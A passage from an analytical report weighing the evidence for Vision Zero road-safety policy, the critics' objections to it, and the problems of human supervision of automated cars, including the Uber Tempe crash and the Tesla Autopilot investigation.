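Norway offers better evidence for the approach. Its parliament adopted Vision Zero in early 2001. Road deaths fell by 2.1 percent a year between 1970 and 2000, and by 6.1 percent a year from then until 2019. Science Norway's *Speed cameras save lives but are politically contentious* reports that Norwegian deaths halved from 2010 while those in the EU fell by 20 percent, and links the difference to low speed limits, cameras and heavy fines. Nævestad and colleagues report that by early 2025 Norway had recorded the lowest road death rate in Europe for nine years in a row.

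Measuring from 2000 makes the fall in road deaths look somewhat larger than it was. That year, 341 people died on Norwegian roads, compared with an average of 306 a year in the 1990s. Politicians often act after a bad year, so part of the later fall may be regression to the mean. According to an analysis by the Institute of Transport Economics (2005), the decline seemed to have stopped between 1996 and 2003. It therefore resumed about two years after parliament's vote. That delay is plausible for a policy that takes time to work, but it is not specific evidence that the policy caused the decline.

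Norway's decline has recently stopped again. Nævestad and colleagues track the number of people killed or seriously injured, averaged over four years to smooth out chance variation. This average fell every year for 22 years, twice as long as any earlier run, then rose slightly in 2023. Deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, or about 2.0 per 100,000 people, just above Sweden's rate.

The 28 percent rise in one year could be chance, because yearly figures in small countries are volatile. If fatal crashes happen independently, the yearly number of deaths typically varies by roughly the square root of its average, or about ten in either direction when the average is a hundred. Two consecutive years would then differ by 24 or more about one time in ten, even if the roads had become no more dangerous. The flat trend is better established than the jump, since deaths had already reached 108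 in 2019.

### Countries and cities where deaths rose

The Netherlands began applying Sustainable Safety, its version of the approach, in 1997. Dutch road deaths fell to 570 in 2013 but had risen to 675 by 2024. Cyclists make up more than a third of those killed and more than two-thirds of those seriously injured. Wegman and Schepers (2024), as summarized by Nævestad and colleagues, describe a persistent rise in bicycle accidents despite the Safe System policy and point especially to crashes involving only one cyclist. They doubt that the country will reach zero by 2050. Sweden has the same weakness, but cycling is so common in the Netherlands that the weakness affects the national total.

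Supporters and opponents of the Safe System approach could both misread New Zealand's record. The country adopted a Safe System strategy in 2010, and annual deaths fell to 253 in 2013, then rose by half to 378 in 2018. A more ambitious programme, Road to Zero, followed in 2020 and lowered speed limits on many roads. The government elected in 2023 abandoned the programme and ordered councils to reverse many of the lower limits by July 2025. Deaths fell below 300 in 2024, before most of the limits had gone back up, so the fall is not evidence for raising them.

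The earlier rise is not clear evidence against the Safe System either, because New Zealand had only partly implemented it. Hirsch and colleagues, also summarized by Nævestad and colleagues, examined 300 pedestrian injury cases there and repeatedly found poor speed management, unsafe vehicles and badly designed streets.

Many American cities took up the name. San Francisco adopted Vision Zero in 2014 and promised to end traffic deaths by 2024. Traffic crashes killed 31 people there in 2014 and more than 40 in 2024. Los Angeles aimed to reach zero by 2025, but its traffic deaths rose from 186 in 2015 to about 300 in 2024. Neither city came close to its target, though both were working against a national rise in road deaths of about a fifth between 2014 and 2024.

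Many of these cities had adopted little more than a slogan. Evenson and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Nævestad and colleagues cite, found that 10.9 percent of American municipalities with more than 50,000 inhabitants had a Vision Zero initiative. Of these, 59 percent had set a date for reaching zero, but only 4.7 percent had a system for regularly measuring progress. San Francisco did have specific measures that worked as intended, including a project that slowed drivers turning left by 1.4 to 1.9 miles per hour. But a city needs many such changes before they affect its annual death toll noticeably.

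The Australian state of Victoria has had a Safe System policy for over fifteen years, yet a quarter of the 469 people Green and colleagues surveyed there did not know the concept. This is a problem for any study that sorts countries into adopters and non-adopters, because researchers cannot tell from the adoption date how much of the approach people were exposed to.

### Measuring how much of the approach Norway had adopted

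Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, defined elements of the approach that a researcher could check. They then examined whether deaths and serious injuries fell as Norway put more of those elements in place, rather than comparing the years before and after 2001.

Nævestad and colleagues had to write most of the definitions themselves, because the International Transport Forum's description of a mature Safe System includes phrases, such as "integrated programme approach", that two researchers could easily interpret differently. The Norwegian criteria for safety management include whether the government has a numerical target, tracks indicators such as speeding, and chooses measures with proven effects, and whether a named body is responsible for each measure. The criteria for roads include whether barriers separate oncoming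 traffic and whether roadsides are free of dangerous objects. A related study of Norway's action plans found that the country met more and more of the management criteria after 2001. Nævestad and colleagues concede that any such checklist is partly a matter of judgement.

Elvik and Nævestad then used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more from year to year than pure chance would produce. In its general form, the model is

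log(expected number of casualties) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x measures one element of the approach and each b is the estimated strength of its association with casualties. If b is −0.1, for example, one more unit of x goes with about 10 percent fewer casualties.

The results were "broadly consistent with theoretical predictions". Elvik and Nævestad state that their models do not support a causal interpretation, though they think one would become plausible if the same patterns appeared in other data. They still conclude it is "highly likely" that adopting the Safe System approach contributed to a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have had.

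Their warning matters because nearly everything that might reduce road deaths in a rich country has increased over the same years. After 2000, Norway got more motorways, better cars and more speed cameras. It also got more smartphones, so a regression on yearly totals could associate smartphones with fewer deaths. When several possible causes increase together, the regression has little information for separating their effects. The "highly likely" judgement therefore rests largely on other studies' findings about barriers and speed, with modest support from the regression. The regression does not reliably estimate how many lives the approach as a whole has saved.

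### Dividing up the Norwegian decline

Another way to answer the question is to add up the known effects of individual measures. Elvik and Høye (2022) did this in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*. Over that period, according to fitted trend lines, deaths fell by 68.6 percent and serious injuries by 50.5 percent.

For each factor, they estimated how many people would have died or been seriously injured without it. For 2010, for instance, the trend line gives 982 people, and their estimate without the road improvements made since 2000 is 1,059. The ratio is 0.927, so the improvements had reduced the total by about 7 percent.

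Combining the factors is harder, because two measures can prevent the same death, as when a barrier saves a driver whom a better airbag would also have saved. Elvik and Høye illustrate this with three invented factors that would reduce casualties by 10, 20 and 30 percent on their own. If the effects are independent, the share of casualties remaining is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, a reduction of about 50 percent. The reduction is 38 percent under a rule that assumes some overlap, and 32 percent under one that assumes more. The total therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly. For their breakdown of the real decline, Elvik and Høye used the rule that assumes some overlap.

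The factors in the analysis explained 59 percent of the fall in deaths and serious injuries. Lower average speeds contributed most, followed by better roads and then safer cars, but no single factor dominated. More seat belt use, speed cameras and bicycle helmets also helped. The analysis left out several other likely causes for lack of data, such as better emergency care, less drink-driving and changes to municipal roads. A small part of the apparent fall may not be real, because the police seem to record a smaller share of serious injuries than they used to.

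Elvik and Høye call their estimates "educated guesses, at best", since nobody can observe what would have happened in Norway without speed cameras. In *Do we know why the number of traffic fatalities is declining?*, also from 2022, they conclude that a strictly scientific explanation of the fall is impossible, although such reconstructions can still give an impression of which known factors mattered more.

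The order of the factors gives some support to the Safe System approach, which concentrates on speed, roads and vehicles. But it doesn't show what would have happened without a national policy, because Norwegians would have bought safer cars anyway.

### Cars, the economy, traffic and the police

Safer cars are the most important rival explanation. Anders Kullgren of the insurer Folksam told the Swedish meeting that better crash protection had cut the risk of death by 85 percent since the 1980s. Carmakers sell similar models across Europe, so safer cars help explain why deaths fell in so many countries at once, but can't easily explain why some did better than others.

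Safer cars are also partly connected to Vision Zero. The Swedish Transport Administration works with nine other countries through Euro NCAP to push car safety well beyond what the law requires, and Swedish researchers and officials helped develop the seat belt reminder that Euro NCAP later rewarded. If Swedish policy improved cars that people also drive in Britain, a comparison between the two countries will underestimate the policy's effect. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Swedish policy contributed to safer cars.

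The economy affects deaths partly through traffic, which grows slowly or not at all during a recession. A graph that starts just before a recession will therefore make the policy in force at the time look effective. Swedish deaths fell from 772 in 1990 to 541 in 1997, in a period that included a severe recession and ended before Vision Zero could have had any effect. They rose again as the economy recovered. The steep fall between 2007 and 2010 coincided with the financial crisis, but also with new speed cameras, lower rural speed limits and the removal of suicides from the count. Elvik and Høye name the business cycle as one of the main influences on road deaths, but their breakdown doesn't include an estimate for it.

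Over longer periods, accounting for traffic volume strengthens the case for the policy. Swedish road traffic grew by almost 9 percent between 2009–2011 and 2023–2025, but deaths still fell. The risk per kilometre therefore fell by a larger percentage than deaths did, and a drop in traffic cannot explain the long-term decline.

Enforcement makes it harder to credit design alone. In Norway, the share of traffic keeping to the speed limit rose from 46 percent in 2006 to 62 percent in 2019, while the authorities put up more cameras and, in 2017 and 2018, raised fines. These measures work by changing what drivers do, often through the threat of punishment. The Safe System approach includes enforcement, so the success of enforcement counts only against a simplified version of the approach, in which governments stop caring about users' behaviour once they accept that people make mistakes.

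### Why single measures are easier to judge

The evidence for median barriers, roundabouts and lower speeds is much stronger than the evidence for Vision Zero as a national policy. This is because researchers can compare, for example, roads that got a median barrier with similar roads that did not. The economy, police force and mix of cars are the same for both, which rules out most rival explanations. No similar comparison is available for a whole country, and there are too few countries to average out their differences.

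Single measures, however, usually explain only a small part of a national decline. In 2001 Norway lowered the speed limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 km of dangerous road, and deaths there fell by 29 percent. That saved about seven lives a year, or 2 percent of Norway's road deaths at the time. Explaining a fall of two-thirds requires combining many such measures, and each one added makes the total estimate less certain.

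It is harder to tell whether governments would have taken these measures without Vision Zero. National death tolls are little help, but the order of decisions provides some evidence. Soon after adopting Vision Zero, Norway lowered the limits on its most dangerous roads, banned a type of guardrail end that could launch cars into the air, and listed the roads that it could convert to the Swedish 2+1 design. Sweden put up its first 2+1 cable barrier the summer after its parliament voted for Vision Zero. It is reasonable to conclude that the policy brought at least some of these changes forward, and that they saved lives. It is not known how many would have come later anyway.

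Interim targets may themselves have also helped reduce deaths. Research that Nævestad and colleagues review suggests that deaths often fall faster after a government sets a numerical target, but the effect tends to fade. Sweden's slowdown after 2013 fits this pattern, though it also fits the simpler explanation that the remaining deaths are harder to prevent.

Much of the approach has yet to be implemented. In 2025, most Swedish road deaths occurred outside built-up areas, and deaths were most common on roads with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h, which are typical of rural roads without a median barrier. By the end of 2018, Norway had built only 340 of the 1,340 km of 2+1 road it considered suitable. Elvik estimated in 2023 that fully following Safe System principles would cut Norwegian deaths by another 50 to 70 percent. This forecast is based on the effects of single measures, and the reduction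 becomes more expensive to achieve as deaths fall.

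## What do critics object to, and which objections hold?

Matts-Åke Belin remembers two groups of early opponents of Vision Zero, according to Judy Green on the blog Cost of Living (2017). Transport economists thought that reaching zero would cost more than it was worth, and each further death prevented on the roads does tend to cost more than the last. Specialists in human error thought that safety work should change road users rather than roads. Later critics objected on grounds of liberty and racial justice.

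In the fullest review of these objections, researchers rejected seven of the thirteen they covered. Some of these researchers had already defended the goal of zero as rational, so the critics' own writing is worth reading.

### Can saving lives on the road cost lives elsewhere?

Tingvall and Haworth presented Vision Zero as a break with the principle of weighing human life against mobility and other benefits. The economic objection is that a government with a limited budget must weigh them against each other. Suppose a county has 100 million kronor. A median barrier on its busiest road would cost 50 million and prevent five deaths. With the other 50 million, the county could rebuild a quiet road and prevent one death, or improve stroke care and prevent four. It would prevent nine deaths in total if it compared the options and chose stroke care, but only six if it always put road deaths first.

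Elvik took the argument further in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). People in richer populations tend to live longer, so a country that spends heavily on measures with little return may become poorer and lose lives to other causes. He designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norwegian road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. He estimated from Norwegian data that one extra person dies for every 25 to 317 million kroner of lost income. Using the 25 million figure, he calculated that the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year while preventing 210, a net increase of about 1,145.

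This result depends on using the lowest figure. At one death per 25 million kroner lost, 1,355 deaths imply a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year. At one death per 317 million, the same loss would cause only about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 100 lives a year on balance. The break-even point is about 161 million, well inside Elvik's range. He also conceded that no study of income and mortality fully met the usual criteria for causation, although he thought a causal link likely. He concluded only that nobody could rule out a net increase in deaths.

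Elvik also objected to the duty that advocates of Vision Zero had appealed to, which was to do whatever one can to keep people from being killed or badly hurt. Taken literally, he argued, this duty would justify a "survival lottery", in which the state kills people chosen at random and uses their organs to save more people. A defender can answer that designers may not kill anyone to save others. That rules out the lottery, but it doesn't settle how the county should spend its second 50 million.

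Defenders usually reply that Vision Zero permits compromises but treats them as temporary. Similarly, the police work within a budget but don't aim for an economically optimal number of killings. Tingvall's 1997 rule lets designers choose the cheapest way to achieve a given gain in safety, but not reject the gain because it costs too much. In practice, Sweden does weigh costs. State agencies prepare cost-benefit analyses for the regional authorities that plan roads, as Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren explain in *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden* (2020).

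Elvik's objection to the principle therefore holds, but his figure of 1,145 extra deaths is too uncertain to be strong evidence. A government may also rarely have to choose between Vision Zero and measures that pass a cost-benefit test. In a separate report, Elvik (1999) estimated that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 deaths a year in Norway, not far short of the 210 in his Vision Zero programme. He later wrote that researchers know the costs and benefits too imprecisely to predict more than a range of outcomes.

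Safety spending can also backfire without any effect on national income. In Green's example, safety measures make a railway so expensive that passengers can no longer afford it and drive instead.

### Do people accept the risk of driving?

Elvebakk (2005) argues in *Ethics and road safety policy* that a large number of deaths does not by itself make a road system unethical. In 2003, 280 people died in Norwegian traffic and 502 by suicide. Norwegians also die every year while skiing, fishing and swimming, and few people call for regulation. Supporters of Vision Zero prefer to compare roads with airlines and workplaces, which are closed systems run by professionals, whereas almost anyone can use a road for their own purposes. Elvebakk considers the choice of comparison partly political. A government that treats roads like an airline accepts more responsibility for road users and claims more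 power over them.

The British transport researcher Richard Allsop supported many of Vision Zero's measures but rejected the idea that safety comes before everything else. *Philosophical Considerations on Vision Zero* (Bany, 2013) quotes his 2005 response to a lecture by Tingvall: "Safety is for living: living is much more than just keeping safe". Firefighters, fishermen and climbers accept some danger in return for something they value.

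When Allsop returned to the subject in 2016, campaigners replied that road users often endanger other people. The Road Danger Reduction Forum, which has its own reservations about Vision Zero, pointed out that drivers endanger pedestrians and cyclists far more than the reverse. Semlyen (2016), in *Zero deaths*, agreed that people take some risks for excitement, as in an acrobatics class, but added that such a class usually has a qualified teacher and that somebody investigates the accidents.

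Elvebakk had already made much of this reply herself. She wrote that drivers who tolerate high risks also decide the risk for the people they might hit, though the reviewers treat her argument as a simple appeal to chosen risk. She thought people who endanger nobody may have a stronger claim to protection, and gave children playing near their homes as an example of people who have no choice. Accepted risk is thus a poor reason to leave a residential street dangerous. Her point about comparisons is harder to answer, because airlines' tolerating almost no deaths doesn't show that roads must meet the same standard.

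### Is the approach paternalistic?

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good and against their will. Ekelund, a Swedish critic whom Bany quotes, wrote in 1999 that forcing people to be more cautious than they want to be is paternalistic, "or even dictatorial". The standard reply is that most of the restrictions protect other people. How well this works depends on the measure:

| Measure | Whom it protects | What it prevents |
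|---|---|---|
| Alcohol interlock | The driver, passengers and everyone nearby | Driving after drinking |
| Closed speed assistance | The driver, passengers and everyone nearby | Speeding |
| Median barrier | The driver who drifts and those coming the other way | Some left turns |
| Compulsory seat belt | Mainly the wearer | Travelling without a belt |
| Ban on motorcycles | Mainly the rider | Riding at all |

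The reply succeeds for the first three rows. It matters for alcohol because, according to American figures from 1997, about a quarter of the children under 15 who died in traffic were killed in crashes involving alcohol. Many of them were riding with the drunk driver.

It is much weaker for the last two rows. Tingvall told an interviewer that there was "no room for motorcycles in Vision Zero" and that society had to stop recruiting new motorcyclists. The main reason for wanting motorcycles gone is to protect the people who ride them, although motorcyclists can also injure pedestrians. The reviewers' conclusion that the major restrictions are "all non-paternalistic" is therefore too sweeping.

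Some paternalism may still be justified. Elvebakk lists several reasons people fail to do what is best for them, such as not knowing how steeply risk rises with speed or lacking the willpower to act on what they know. Scandinavian governments can also defend belt laws by pointing to the cost of treating the injured. A belt reminder needs less justification than either argument provides, because most unbelted Swedes already favoured belts and the buzzer helped them do what they wanted.

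In later work, Elvebakk distinguished laws from devices. A law against drunk driving adds the risk of punishment but leaves the driver able to break it, while an alcohol interlock removes the option. That is a loss of freedom, even if nobody has a right to drive drunk, and it matters more when the device is wrong or an emergency makes the forbidden act reasonable. Cameras and in-car recorders also raise a privacy problem, though Scandinavians in a 2012 survey by Eriksson and Bjørnskau were fairly willing to accept speed cameras, speed assistance and data recorders.

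### Who gets policed, and who gets protected?

Police in New York used Vision Zero to justify a campaign against electric bicycles, many of which belonged to immigrants who delivered food. Lee (2018) reports that in 2017 the police confiscated more than 900 of these bicycles and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses. A worker who missed the court date faced an arrest warrant. There was little evidence that the delivery workers were causing serious injuries, and Lee regards the campaign as racial control in the name of safety.

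Conner (2016) describes a wider pattern that he calls "broken taillight policing". Officers stop people for minor faults, mostly in Black neighbourhoods, and the cases go to courts that he considers racist. This takes police time that could go towards dangerous driving, and it makes residents less willing to support any enforcement. When Portland consulted local groups about its Vision Zero plan, they opposed higher fines and police checkpoints, mainly because they feared racial profiling.

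Defenders reply that these are faults of American policing, not Vision Zero. They are partly right, because confiscating delivery bicycles does little to prevent deaths and puts the responsibility back on the user. But the Safe System approach includes enforcement, and a city that adopts it can send out police much sooner than it can rebuild a junction. The objection holds for cities that rely on police stops. It applies less to a median barrier, which works the same way whoever is driving, although officials still decide which neighbourhood gets one.

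Elvebakk noticed another inequality, which arises even without the police. If the aim is to reduce the number of deaths, money goes first to busy roads, where each kilometre of barrier saves the most lives. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but people on quiet roads may then face a higher risk on every trip. Cost-benefit analysis, which Vision Zero's founders rejected partly on moral grounds, is known for the same problem.

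Planetizen's *All Vehicle Traffic Imposes Danger. Vision Zero Requires Vehicle Travel Reduction Policies* reports a complaint from pedestrians and cyclists that Sweden made car occupants safer at their expense. Swedish statistics support part of this, because deaths in cars have fallen sharply while deaths among cyclists have not, but they do not show that one trend caused the other. The same article notes that New York's plan does not address the amount of traffic at all, although fewer cars would also mean less danger.

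### Is it irrational to aim for zero?

When the Swedish government consulted public bodies on Vision Zero in the 1990s, Jämtland's county council and the municipality of Täby called the goal unrealistic. In 2005, Roos and Nyberg interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety, most of whom considered the goal important but unrealistic. Some thought an impossible vision was meaningless, and others thought it was the only morally acceptable one.

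Critics fear that an impossible goal will make people stop trying. Long (2012), writing about mining and construction, argued that "zero harm" targets prepare workers for failure and make them cynical. Allsop (2016) raised a slightly different worry in *Vision Zero is flawed*, that talk of eliminating deaths may distract from the more urgent task of continuing to reduce them.

Rosencrantz (2006) found several problems with the Swedish goal but concluded that it was rational because it guides action. A government can move closer to a goal such as equality or the abolition of human trafficking without ever reaching it, and nobody would propose an acceptable number of trafficking victims as the long-term aim.

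The psychological evidence does not settle whether Vision Zero's goal is demotivating. Locke and Latham's (2002) research shows that harder goals usually produce more effort, but only if people are committed to the goal and able to reach it, and the critics dispute that they can reach it. No study has shown that Vision Zero demotivated the people working on Swedish or Norwegian roads. Sweden's road administration persisted after the country missed its target for 2007, drawing up a new system with regular follow-ups, which Sørensen, Elvik and colleagues (2007) describe in *A new Objective for Road Safety in Sweden*.

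Interim targets are supposed to solve the problem by being achievable, but they can be unrealistic too. Norway's limit for 2030 is 350 people killed or seriously injured, of whom no more than 50 may die, according to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration. Norway had 111 road deaths in 2025, so it would have to cut deaths by more than half in five years. Missing a target date also gives critics a clear failure to point to, as happened in San Francisco in 2024, whereas the original Swedish goal had no deadline.

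Some campaigners object to targets above zero. The United Kingdom adopted a Safe System strategy in 2026 that aims for 65 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries by 2035. Living Streets, a charity that promotes walking, calculated in Comment Central's *Why the road safety strategy doesn't go far enough* that Britain could meet this target even if at least 10,000 more people died before then. The figure usefully shows how many deaths an interim target can allow, but under any strategy that takes years to work, including Vision Zero, some people will die before it takes full effect.

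### Who exactly has to act?

Vision Zero's vagueness has done more visible damage than its ambition. Parliament set a target for the whole country without dividing it among the authorities that had to meet it. Värnild and colleagues studied ten of Sweden's 21 county transport plans for 2014–2025, choosing the ten that set aside money for safety on both state and municipal roads, which suggested an above-average interest in safety. In the 637 passages where planners gave reasons for building or changing roads, they rarely referred to the national goal that contains Vision Zero. They most often cited accessibility, public transport, walking and cycling. A cycle path may protect cyclists whatever reason the plan gives for it, so the roads could be safer than the plans suggest.

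The same problem affected Sweden's attempt to put designers' duties into law, which Belin and Tillgren trace from 1997 to 2009. It began with a road accident that killed two men in 1998. The National Society for Road Safety, a voluntary organization, blamed the Swedish Road Administration for the deaths, and the newspaper Expressen took up the criticism. In 1999 the government responded with an eleven-point programme that included an inquiry into designers' responsibility and an evaluation of the society's public funding.

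The inquiry proposed a law covering all system designers, but the government never introduced it. A later inquiry considered it impossible to bind so many people and organizations at once, and suggested starting with those who build and run public roads. Another, in 2008, proposed including municipal streets. In 2003 the government set up a road traffic inspectorate, but as a unit of the Road Administration with no legal basis of its own. The inspectorate criticized its parent agency for lacking a safety culture. It closed when the government reorganized the transport authorities in 2009.

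The European Union eventually forced a limited change in Swedish law. A 2008 directive, which Sweden had opposed during negotiations, required safety management on the main trans-European roads. The new Swedish Transport Agency proposed a law covering all road authorities, and a majority of the bodies consulted wanted to go further than the directive required. The Road Administration replied that the cost estimates were too vague for it to take a position. The government then limited the law to the trans-European network, which makes up about 20 percent of the national road network but carries 62 percent of its traffic. On those roads, the state must "systematically and continuously" take the measures necessary to prevent serious injuries.

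The government stopped there, citing excessive costs and extra regulation. So it weighed safety against money when deciding how far the designers' duty should extend, which Elvik wanted and Vision Zero's founders had hoped to avoid.

Belin and Tillgren explain the outcome with a theory by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Almost everybody supported holding designers responsible as long as "designers" meant nearly everyone. Narrowing the proposals to road authorities made the law more precise and easier to write, but it also put the burden on a few organized bodies, which then had a clear reason to oppose it. The benefits were spread over millions of road users who had no organization to fight for them.

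Belin and Tillgren are not sure that the lack of a law was a failure. Over the same years, the government spent more on safer roads and speed cameras and pressed carmakers through Euro NCAP, and these measures may have made a law less necessary. Belin worked for the Swedish Transport Administration, which took over from the Road Administration, so he was not a detached observer.

Other researchers believe that designers still carry too little responsibility. Fahlquist raised the possibility that Vision Zero is a "toothless tiger", because nothing happens to a designer who ignores it. McAndrews (2013) doubted that an ethical code could make experts do more than they chose to. Van der Burg and Van Gorp (2005) found that the lorry trailer engineers they studied thought their job was to obey traffic law and build a strong, economical trailer. The engineers did not feel responsible for making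 it safer than the law required.

This complaint accurately describes Sweden up to 2009. It is less certain that a legal duty would have saved lives. Railways and aviation have such duties and far fewer deaths, but they also have professional operators. Nobody has compared otherwise similar road authorities with and without a legal duty.

### Few deaths do not prove that a road is safe

James Reason, the psychologist who classified errors as slips, lapses and mistakes, argued in 2000 that accident counts are a poor measure of safety. A badly run organization can avoid accidents for years by chance, while a well-run one can still have them. When accidents are already rare, another year without one is weak evidence of how the organization would cope with something new.

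His point is strongest for small numbers. If a stretch of road averages one death every five years, and the deaths occur independently, the chance of no deaths in any five-year period is still 37 percent. A council that takes five years without a death as proof of safety may leave a dangerous road as it is. National totals are much more informative because they include hundreds of deaths, but they are almost useless for judging the risk of rare disasters such as a tunnel fire or a bridge collapse.

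Sweden partly meets this objection by tracking twelve indicators as well as deaths. An indicator such as the share of drivers who keep to the speed limit can reveal a problem before anybody dies. Dekker (2017) warns that industrial managers who earn bonuses for low accident figures have a reason to hide accidents. Hiding a road death is harder, but the difference between police and hospital figures for injured cyclists shows that less visible harm can easily go uncounted.

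### Do protected drivers take more risks?

Ekelund feared that people would become careless if the government took over responsibility for their safety. Elvebakk raised a similar possibility, that drivers' sense of responsibility might weaken while road safety still depended on it. Neither offers evidence that hearing designers are responsible makes people behave worse, and it seems unlikely that many drivers know how Swedish policy divides responsibility.

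The other claim is that people drive less carefully when they feel better protected, which researchers call behavioural adaptation or risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had saved occupants but encouraged riskier driving, and that the resulting harm to pedestrians offset much of the gain. Later evidence on seat belts does not support such a large effect. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as belt use rose and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others more.

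Drivers do seem to adapt to some devices. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) observed taxis near Oslo and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, but found no comparable effect for airbags. Drivers can feel better brakes every day but notice an airbag's effect only in a crash. The taxi drivers were not randomly assigned their cars, so the comparison is only suggestive.

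The Swedish 2+1 roads also fit this pattern. Drivers went slightly faster on some of them after the barrier went up, but deaths still fell sharply. That fall was measured on real roads, so it already includes any harm from the extra speed. Laboratory crash tests don't include that harm, so a designer who relies only on them will tend to overestimate how many lives a device saves.

Grill and Fahlquist (2012) suggest that adaptation is more likely to be a problem with systems that prevent collisions throughout a trip than with alcohol interlocks. An interlock checks the driver once and then does nothing for the rest of the journey, so it gives the driver no reason to pay less attention. A collision-prevention system takes over part of the driver's task, and pilots have become complacent with comparable equipment. The danger should be greatest when a car does nearly all the driving but still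 needs a human to notice its mistakes.

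## What happens when a driver must supervise an automated car?

A driver supervising a partly automated car does very little for long periods, but must notice the rare moment when the car steers, brakes or accelerates wrongly and act within seconds. The better the car drives, the less practice the driver gets and the less reason the driver seems to have to keep watching.

### Why reliable automation makes people worse supervisors

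The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator, whose job is then usually to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some industrial plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

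Taking over is difficult for two reasons. Manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may handle it like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what is going on. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two, and the situation is probably unusual, since the car would otherwise have dealt with it.

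An invented example shows how this affects safety. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and its driver misses one error in 50. An error then gets past both of them every 50,000 km. A software update makes errors ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and now misses one in five. An error still gets past both every 50,000 km, so the car is no safer. If the driver instead misses one in ten, the distance doubles to 100,000 km, still far less than the tenfold improvement in the software. Better automation can therefore make a driver less attentive and still make the car safer. Crash data are needed to determine which effect is larger in practice.

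### Who takes the blame: the Tempe crash

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure despite having had only limited control over what the system did. They protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the operators, relying on misleading readings, shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation from the control room's design and the managers' neglect of maintenance.

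On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. It also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, for instance from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each time discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

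Uber had also removed safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors, however, decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

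Elish's idea therefore describes the prosecution better than the investigation, which criticized the company at length. It also only partly fits the operator, who could have braked and whose phone use at work was a violation rather than a slip. But psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Uber gave the task to one person after disabling the system that could have braked when she didn't. She can deserve blame for using her phone while Uber remains responsible for relying on her alone.

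### The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot

Millions of car owners do similar work without training or pay. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove into a lorry crossing the highway. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. Dobbe (2022) recounts in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that the NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers but also found that Tesla's design had "permitted the car driver's overreliance on the automation".

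NHTSA began a broader investigation in August 2021 after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. The agency set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What the Tesla did | Crashes | How it happened |
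|---|---|---|
| Hit something in its path | 211 | Neither the car nor the driver reacted properly in time |
| Slid off a slippery road | 145 | The driver used Autosteer on a surface with poor grip |
| Drifted out of its lane | 111 | The driver moved the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realizing it, while cruise control stayed on |

Thirteen of the crashes in the first row killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the crashes in that row, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, the driver would have had at least five seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in five seconds, but it needs only about 90 metres to stop, on the assumptions behind the Swedish stopping distances. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with suitable data, drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before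 impact.

These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so the checks had failed to ensure that they were attentive. The figures do not measure how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention, because they cover only crashes and leave out attentive drivers who braked in time.

Design also contributed to the drivers' errors. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed their assistance. Tesla's approach discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving and created the confusion behind the crashes in the last row of the table. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA also objected to the name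 "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

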